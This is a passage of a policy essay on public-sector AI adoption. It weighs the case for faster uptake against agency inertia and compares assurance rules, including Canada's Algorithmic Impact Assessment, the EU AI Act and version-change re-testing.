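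Finally, she argues that if agencies wait, pressure to automate will build until a crisis or a new administration releases it, and they will then adopt AI in a hurry. She says that by then the systems will be more powerful and more dangerous than today's, and agencies will have fewer suppliers to choose from and no experienced staff to test them. If she is right, people who worry about hasty deployment should want more adoption today.

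But the fourth premise is a forecast, and a late adopter has advantages too. It can buy a tool whose faults other governments have already found. Early adoption may also fail to produce good habits. Forethought warns that steady adoption might make officials less alert to the risks or lead them to want more automation than they can handle. Experience of testing and correcting AI would prepare an agency for a crisis, and it would not get that experience from five years of launching systems without checking them.

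The argument also doesn't support a general order to hurry. Vaintrob writes that no single measure controls the pace of adoption, and that loud calls for more AI may lead agencies to buy weak tools for show. She would rather agencies hired technical staff, built testing capacity and sped up purchases of already vetted products. Most of her proposals would be equally useful to agencies that want to adopt AI slowly and those that want to adopt it quickly.

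### Why agencies move slowly

People who work on AI inside government mostly complain of too much caution rather than recklessness, which suggests that agencies are not rushing to adopt it. For an April 2026 study, Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight US agencies, who described a hierarchical culture in which the safe choice is to do nothing new. Agencies start drawing up a budget a year and a half before the financial year it covers, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Getting permission to survey the public about a new service can take six to nine months.

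Several technologists who had expanded a pilot credited a supervisor who let them experiment. White House orders, under both Biden and Trump, often gave them official backing. Pressure from the top therefore does seem to change what officials dare to do, but in these cases it helped them overcome inertia, and nothing suggests that it led them to skip a test. However, the interviewees' job is to spread technology, and a lawyer or tester in the same agency might describe the same delay as diligence.

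The wrong kind of pressure to adopt AI can backfire. Brookings argues in a January 2026 commentary that DOGE gave staff a reason to resist AI by presenting it as a way to cut their numbers. Employees who expect a tool to replace them can delay a pilot or quietly block it. This is plausible, though Brookings gives no count of blocked pilots.

No good survey seems to have asked officials directly why they adopt AI. The ten-country survey by Esnaashari and colleagues comes closest, but its evidence is indirect. About 80% of the people who used generative AI said it made them more productive, which is reason enough to use it. Fewer than 20% of users in Britain, the EU and the United States said it had raised what their employers expected of them. In South Africa, where organisations had adopted AI most widely, more than half said so. When the Department for Work and Pensions interviewed 19 Copilot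 users, they talked about curiosity and about encouragement from managers and colleagues.

None of this suggests a race to adopt AI. But the fieldwork for the ten-country survey took place in March 2025, before the strongest official demands for speed, and a third of the respondents worked in education. A teacher's reasons for using ChatGPT are a poor guide to those of a programme manager with a launch date. The survey does show how slowly rules reach the people they apply to. Only 8% of the British respondents had heard of Britain's guidance on generative AI, which had been published more than a year earlier.

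### What the public makes of it

About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about the spread of AI, up from 37% four years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by Brookings. Only 17% expect AI to be good for the country over the next two decades, and 16% trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time. These questions are about AI and government in general, so the results don't show how benefit claimants would feel about a tool that got them a correct answer sooner.

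In a survey of more than 13,000 air travellers, opinions of American airport security had improved, but respondents credited friendlier staff rather than the face-matching machines that had helped to shorten the queues. The machines may have contributed to that friendliness, since staff who no longer compare passports all day have more time for people. Brookings notes that satisfaction with services is an important source of trust in government. This gives impatient ministers a reason to take care, because a tool that works could win people over, while a conspicuous failure could make later launches harder.

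### How a slow agency launches in haste

The interviews describe agencies that struggle to make progress, while earlier audits and inquiries describe systems that were launched too early. Both can be accurate, because most of the delay comes before there is a system to test. Suppose a tool takes 18 months of budgeting and contract work, then three months of testing. Cutting the testing to one month shortens the project by less than 10%. But by then the minister has announced the launch date and the money is spent, so testing is the only stage that can still be shortened.

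The two pictures also concern different decisions. Buying a large new system is slow, but using an existing one for a new task can take an afternoon, as when DOGE's engineer sorted the VA's contracts with a model the agency already had, or when a police employee asked Copilot about a football club. An agency can be years behind in buying new systems and still be far too quick to put its existing ones to new uses.

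Brookings found that nearly 60% of US agencies' AI uses with a reported project stage were still pilots or had not yet gone live. That might reflect careful trials or projects stalled for lack of money. Some of these systems may also already be affecting people despite their convenient label, like ICE's licence plate reader.

Delays in staffing and contracting can directly cause agencies to skip safeguards. HMRC dropped its payroll check after the experienced staff it was counting on were delayed, and FEMA gave up the right to demand tests because a new contract would have taken too long. This is Forethought's fourth premise on a small scale, with a missed deadline in place of a national crisis. The FEMA case also suggests that contracting is the safest process to speed up. If FEMA had been able to sign a new contract in weeks, it could have kept both its deadline and its right to test the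 system.

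## Assurance requirements that could keep pace with adoption

An agency that tests a system once, before launch, learns how one version handled the cases it had at the time. Six months later, the supplier may have replaced the model, ten times as many people may depend on the system, and staff may have found new uses for it. To keep up, a rule needs a trigger for a new check: a date, a launch, a change of model, growth in the number of people affected, or an incident. Each of these would have prompted a check at a useful time in at least one earlier case.

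| What sets off the check | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|
| A date | The VA's survivor letters, whose flaws lasted for years after launch |
| A launch | Michigan's fraud software, whose errors a trial on old cases would have revealed |
| A change of model | GPT-6.2 Astra, which guessed more often than the model it replaced |
| Growth | HMRC's child benefit checks, which grew rapidly after the first seven weeks |
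| An incident | Robodebt, after the 2017 tribunal ruling against income averaging |

### Deadlines and expiry dates

A date is the simplest trigger because nobody has to notice that anything has changed. The US memo M-25-21 set a deadline of April 2026, and agencies responded by withdrawing some systems and relabelling others. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) proposes something stricter, a *sunset clause* under which a system that poses a high risk to human rights would get permission to run for a set period and would then stop unless someone approved it again. Most rules instead let a system run until someone objects.

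The threat to stop a system is credible only if the agency can manage without it. If the clerks who used to calculate housing payments have left, stopping the system would leave families without rent money, so the approving body would probably extend permission whatever the review found. An agency therefore needs a working fallback. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, in *Governing with AI*, recommend fallback procedures and stress tests because systems break down. In 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre disabled 647 systems and left people without essential services for weeks. A fallback for such breakdowns would also let an agency switch off a system that fails its review.

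Expiry dates create a lot of work too. The VA has 90 high-impact uses of AI in operation. If re-approving each one took a team two weeks a year, the VA would need nearly four teams. If all 90 permissions expired on the same day, reviewers would have to skim, so spreading the dates over the year would be better.

Xavier proposes reviews every three or six months, covering incidents, near misses, model updates and changes in how much a system does on its own. He built this framework from other people's research and has not tried it in an agency. Quarterly reviews would be too slow to catch every new model, but they could catch gradual changes that other checks miss, such as staff checking a little less each month.

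### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, binding since 2019, applies to technology that makes or assists a decision about a person's rights, privileges or interests. This includes software that only follows fixed rules, so the directive would have covered a scheme like Robodebt.

Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes this as a questionnaire that the department fills in at the start of the design phase and again when it has built the system. The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, with the most points for the data the system uses (55) and its effects on people (52). Another 41 questions cover safeguards and are worth up to 75 points. A department that earns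 at least 80% of the safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level.

The 2023 text of the directive sets these duties, among others:

| Impact level | Risk score | Outside expert review | Final decision | Approval to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | Up to 25% | None | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
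| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's top official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, the department must also consult its lawyers, set up tests for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

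A single safeguard point can decide whether a person has to make the final decision and whether the department's top official has to approve the launch. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III, where both requirements apply. If its safeguards earn 60 points, a deduction lowers the score to 45%, or Level II, where neither does. With 59 points, it stays in Level III. Rewarding safeguards makes sense, but this scoring does it by letting departments drop two other safeguards.

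A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is a sensible penalty on questions about safeguards, but on questions about risks it makes the system look safer. A department that has never checked its data for errors could get a lower risk score than one that checked and found some. Giving unknown risks the highest score would encourage departments to find out.

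There is little evidence on how well departments comply. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments were for systems at the immigration department. Either that department automates far more decisions than the others, or the others publish less. The report also found that IT units often ran the early assessments, although a Canadian official thought technical experts might lack the legal and social knowledge to complete them.

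In November 2025 Canada published a register of 409 AI systems at 42 federal bodies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% were for internal use. Dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would not give a compliance rate, since the directive covers only decisions about clients. But internal use alone doesn't show that a system falls outside the directive, because a tool that helps an officer sort applications can still affect the applicants.

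The register may also miss systems. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled it from existing sources, such as published assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, so an undocumented system would probably be absent. Das and colleagues found that the entries describe technical capabilities well but leave out how much discretion staff have, what training they get and how they deal with uncertain results. They did not audit the systems themselves, so their work can't show how many departments broke the rules.

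The Canadian government has recognised some of these gaps. Its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists monitoring of implementation and the number of organisations the directive excludes among the issues to address. In June 2025 Canada amended the directive to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring. An earlier draft, in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would require departments to record complaints and instances of staff overruling the system, and to send the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary of their compliance before launch. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board can choose a penalty for breaking the rules, but a breach doesn't automatically require the system to stop.

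Other proposals use far fewer questions to classify systems. Xavier would look at the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and whether officials can reverse an error. Mackenzie-Gray Scott asks how much a task varies and whether a mistake could interfere with someone's human rights. He considers AI suitable for routine tasks where mistakes are minor and easy to undo, but unjustifiable for varied tasks where mistakes are serious. Routine tasks with serious consequences, such as calculating a benefit, are the difficult case for him because reviewers stop checking a system that has proved reliable.

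His rule against AI in varied, serious work seems too strict if it covers tools that only advise. In the Los Angeles trial of a benefits chatbot, a caseworker stayed in charge, and correct answers rose most in the hardest cases. But his two questions are hard to manipulate, and an official could answer them in an afternoon.

### What Europe and Australia require

The EU's AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the companies that develop them, but it also places some on the public bodies that use them. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for benefits, evaluate evidence for the police or help examine asylum claims. Before first using such a system, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment has to state whom the system will affect, how often and for how long the body will use it, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and how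 people can complain. The body must send the results to the national supervisor and register its use of the system in an EU database.

Once the system is running, the body must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. The body must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If the body has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the supplier and the supervisor.

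The label matters as much in Europe as in the United States. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. Like the US memo, the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

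Public bodies were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until supporting standards and guidance were ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those used in benefits, policing and asylum. It also wanted to drop organisations' general duty to ensure their staff understand AI, and have governments encourage such training instead. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), Regulation 2026/1744 has since revised the schedule for several high-risk duties.

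There was a reasonable case for delay, since suppliers can't show that they meet an unfinished standard. But the Act as passed in 2024 gave public bodies until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless the design changed significantly before then. A body that launches a system shortly before the duties begin can therefore have years longer to comply than one that launches shortly afterwards. A later starting date lets more systems get this extra time, and a body in a hurry has a reason to launch before that date.

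Australia relies mainly on an administrative policy from its Digital Transformation Agency, which strengthened it in December 2025. Government agencies must name an official responsible for each significant use of AI, keep an internal register of these uses and assess their impact. The new duties take effect in stages. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will also require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs that use personal information. The Robodebt commission had recommended more, including a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

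### When the supplier replaces the model

Canadian departments must update their assessment when a system's functions or scope change, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a significant modification calls for a new one. The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A supplier can avoid a new assessment by arguing that a new model behind the same screen is only a routine update. Relins and Birks argue instead that approving one version of a model "says nothing about its successors". That is a little too strong, since two versions usually have a lot in common, but an office can't tell which faults are new without checking the new version.

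Speed makes the problem much worse. Suppose a benefits office takes eight weeks to assess a model, and its supplier replaces the model every 30 days. The assessors start on version 1 the day it is released and finish on day 56, 26 days after version 2 has replaced it. They then start on version 3, released on day 60, and finish on day 116, again 26 days after its replacement. The office never uses a version it has finished assessing. A second team would let it assess every version, but each assessment would still finish 26 days after the version was replaced. The Pentagon's 30-day rule would create a similar problem for any department that read it as an order to install every release.

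One option is to *fix the version*, which means using an old model until a newer one has passed assessment. In this example, the supplier would have to keep version 1 available for 116 days. The office needs 56 days to assess it, then uses it for 60 more while the assessors wait for version 3 and examine it. The office would always have an assessed model, between two and four months old. Suppliers often retire old versions, so the contract has to guarantee those 116 days.

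Keeping an old model also means keeping its faults. Suppose the office decides 10,000 cases a month, the current model gets 100 of them wrong, and each monthly release reduces errors by 3% on average. Over a year, the office would make 1,200 errors if it kept the same version and about 1,020 if it installed every release. But if one release halfway through the year had a fault that tripled errors until the next release, installing every release would lead to about 1,190 errors, almost as many as never updating. The safer policy depends on how often releases go wrong and how quickly the office notices.

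With *automated re-testing*, the office could avoid most of both problems. It would keep a bank of closed cases with known answers, run each new version on them overnight, and switch only if the results were at least as good. In the example, it would skip the faulty release and make about 1,020 errors over the year. The bank has to be large. If the error rate rose from 1% to 2%, the office would see about 40 errors instead of 20 in 2,000 cases, which is very unlikely to be chance, but about four instead of two in 200 cases, which could easily be chance. The supplier must not see the cases, or it could train the next model on them. A test on closed cases also can't show whether a more fluent model makes caseworkers less careful.

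The office can also *re-assess only what changed*. Suppose that law and privacy take three of the eight weeks, staff training and appeals take two, and the model itself takes three. A new model leaves most of the first five weeks' work valid, so the office can repeat only the last three weeks. If it installs each release at once, its assessment is up to date for nine days out of every 30. If automated tests reduce the three weeks to two days, the assessment is up to date for 28.

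It is hard to judge what has changed. If the new model can edit records as well as read them, the legal and staffing questions have to be considered again, even if the supplier calls it an upgrade. Under the AI Act, planned changes that a supplier describes in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This works better for predictable updates, such as retraining on new data, than for a general-purpose model whose next abilities even its developer may not foresee.

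| Approach | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | The office always uses a model it has fully assessed | Known faults stay longer, and the supplier must cooperate |
| Automated re-testing | A check takes days instead of weeks | It finds only the kinds of error in the test cases |
| Re-assess what changed | Legal and staffing work remains useful | Someone may misjudge, or understate, the change |

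These approaches work best together. The office could keep the old version until the new one passes the automated test, and repeat the full assessment once a year or whenever the model gains a new power.

### When more people depend on the system

Existing rules rely on growth in a system's use less than on any other trigger for reassessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests that departments may review an assessment more often if a system has high volumes or affects many clients, but sets no threshold. A European public body must state how often it will use a high-risk system and update its assessment if that changes, but it judges for itself when an update is necessary.

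A firmer rule would set thresholds in advance, such as a new check when a system has affected 1,000 people, then 10,000, then 100,000. Under this rule, HMRC would have had to look at the results of its first 1,000 child benefit enquiries before opening thousands more. An agency could evade the rule by dividing one system into regional systems that each stay below the threshold. It could also count users instead of the people they make decisions about. A chatbot used by 20 caseworkers would then count as affecting 20 people, though it may affect 10,000 families if each caseworker handles 500.

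Systems also grow by taking on new tasks. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes *use-case authorisation*, under which an agency may use a system only for the tasks and settings it has declared, and must apply again before using it for anything else. The rule would have applied to the VA's contracts tool. It is much easier to enforce for a benefits calculator than for an office assistant, because staff can give an assistant a new task by typing a sentence. For an assistant, a short list of forbidden uses, with logs an auditor can search, may be more realistic than authorising each task.

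More users also call for more oversight, but some oversight costs rise faster than others. To estimate an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, an agency has to check about 1,800 random cases, whether the system decides 50,000 cases a year or 5 million. The work of correcting errors, however, grows with the number of decisions. At a 5% error rate, the smaller system makes 2,500 wrong decisions a year and the larger one 250,000, and each may need an appeal, a repayment and an apology. An oversight budget could therefore have a fixed part for measuring errors and a part for correcting them that rises with the number of decisions.

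Governments could instead set aside a share of their AI spending for oversight. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites a total of more than 1,500 British public-sector AI contracts, reportedly worth £3.35 billion. One per cent of that would be £33.5 million, about three times the government's new fund for assurance methods. But a share of spending would provide almost nothing for overseeing tools that are nearly free, so a charge per decision would be fairer. Either kind of budget would also need an auditor, because a department could appear to meet its target by giving existing IT staff a new job title.

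### When something goes wrong

An incident trigger needs a definition of an incident and someone required to report it. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A public body that notices one must tell the supplier immediately. Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants compulsory reporting in Britain, either in a new public register or as part of the existing transparency standard, so that departments can learn from each other's mistakes.

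Xavier would attach consequences to such reports by having agencies decide in advance that a certain pattern of incidents would automatically trigger an independent review or a suspension. Officials would be less tempted to explain away a bad result, since they would have agreed on the rule before anyone's career depended on the answer.

An automatic stop rule needs a large enough sample, however, to distinguish a real rise in errors from chance. Suppose an agency normally gets 2% of cases wrong. It checks 100 random cases a month and suspends the system if more than 4% of them are wrong. Chance alone would cause a false alarm in about 5% of months, so the probability of at least one in a year is nearly 50%, and managers would soon learn to ignore the rule. If the true error rate rose to 6%, the agency would still miss it in more than a quarter of months. Checking four times as many cases,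 or 400 a month, would cut the probability of a false alarm in a year to about 4%, and the agency would catch the rise to 6% in about 94% of months.

Reporting rules fail when nobody recognises the incident. A letter with the wrong amount looks like one with the right amount, and the people best placed to notice may not know that software was involved. Officials may also choose not to report incidents if reports count against them. An agency with many reports may have a bad system or unusually honest staff, so ranking agencies by their incident reports is a poor idea. Canada's draft rule on recording complaints and overrides avoids part of this problem, because staff would record easily identified events without first deciding whether anything serious had happened.

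### Who gets to test, and who can refuse

An agency needs the right to carry out a check, whatever triggers it. The 2023 Canadian text reserves the government's right to access and test suppliers' software, and to bring in outsiders to audit it, when an investigation or court case requires it. FEMA's contract gave it no comparable right. An agency also needs to be able to leave a supplier, because otherwise it has little power to insist on anything else. Mackenzie-Gray Scott adds exit rights, under which the government would keep its data and logs and could replace one component without rebuilding the whole system.

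Suppliers may refuse these terms to a small government. Régis and colleagues recommend that governments buy together, as some did with vaccines, so that clauses suppliers call "non-standard" become normal. Joint buying could also give many governments the same faulty model at once, so it would be wise to negotiate common terms with several suppliers.

Relins and Birks want a British body with much stronger powers over general-purpose models in policing. It would decide which uses may go ahead, require new tests when a model changes and suspend approvals that the evidence no longer supports. It would have to be independent of vendors, police forces and the parts of government that have promised savings from AI, and it would publish its methods so that others could check its work. They concede that no country has a body quite like this. Police.AI, Britain's national centre for AI in policing,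 and the AI safety institutes in other countries lack the combination of powers and independence that they want.

Relins and Birks would pause all operational use until such a body has enough evidence on specific police tasks. They would also have forces choose a narrow tool wherever one can do the job, and record their reasons when they choose something else. They argue that evidence gathered after launch comes too late, because by then a force will find it hard to give up the tool.

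They also argue that results from one setting transfer poorly to another, so each deployment has to produce its own evidence under real conditions. If that is right, a complete pause would prevent the research needed to end it, a problem they don't resolve. One solution is a *shadow trial*, in which the model works on live cases but the officers who decide them never see its output. Researchers later compare its output with the officers' decisions. This produces evidence from real police work without exposing suspects or victims to the model's mistakes. Learning how officers would react to the output would need a second, smaller trial.

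*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, goes beyond policing and calls for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. It also criticises developers' ability to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often know less and have less power to prevent harm. This criticism is compatible with Xavier's warning that governments can't hand their responsibility to vendors. If a supplier's fault leads to a wrong benefit decision, the agency should correct the decision at once and then recover the cost from the supplier.

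Mackenzie-Gray Scott also wants an independent regulator, answerable to Parliament, with the power to block deployments and enforce audits. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs wrote forewords to his paper, but no law has resulted yet. The government had two months to respond to the committee's September report, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

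### Paperwork, large vendors and delay

Critics can object that such rules produce forms nobody reads. Das and colleagues, who favour accountability, warn that registers risk turning it into "a performative compliance exercise". The wording of a duty can encourage this. The 2023 Canadian text requires departments to develop processes for testing and monitoring, but a department can describe a good process without reporting the results. It would be more useful, and often shorter, to ask for the error rate, the number of cases checked, the date and the model version. False or flattering figures are also easier to challenge than a general commitment to quality.

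Testing rules can favour large suppliers because much of the cost of testing is fixed. If an independent test costs £200,000, it adds 0.4% to a £50 million contract but 20% to a £1 million one. A small firm with a better product might not bid. The government could pay for the test itself, or have one body test a product and share the results with every interested agency, as Régis and colleagues suggest for evaluation reports in general. But busy buyers may then treat the first few products on the tested list as the only safe choices. Exit rights help because they let a smaller firm compete for part of a system later.

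Régis and colleagues also argue that waiting until every risk is gone would be a mistake, and that people will lose confidence in public services that fall far behind private ones. Apart from the pause in policing, few of these proposals would make agencies wait that long. In Canada, a Level I system needs a questionnaire but no outside review or special approval, so a department can launch a low-risk tool quickly.

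Eight weeks of assessment for a high-risk tool is a loss to people who apply during those weeks and would have got an earlier answer with the tool. But an agency can start the assessment before the finished product arrives. In the benefits office example, five of the eight weeks went on law, privacy, staff and appeals, which depend little on the exact version of the model. The office could do that work, and build its bank of test cases, while it negotiates the contract. Only the three weeks on the model itself would have to wait for delivery.
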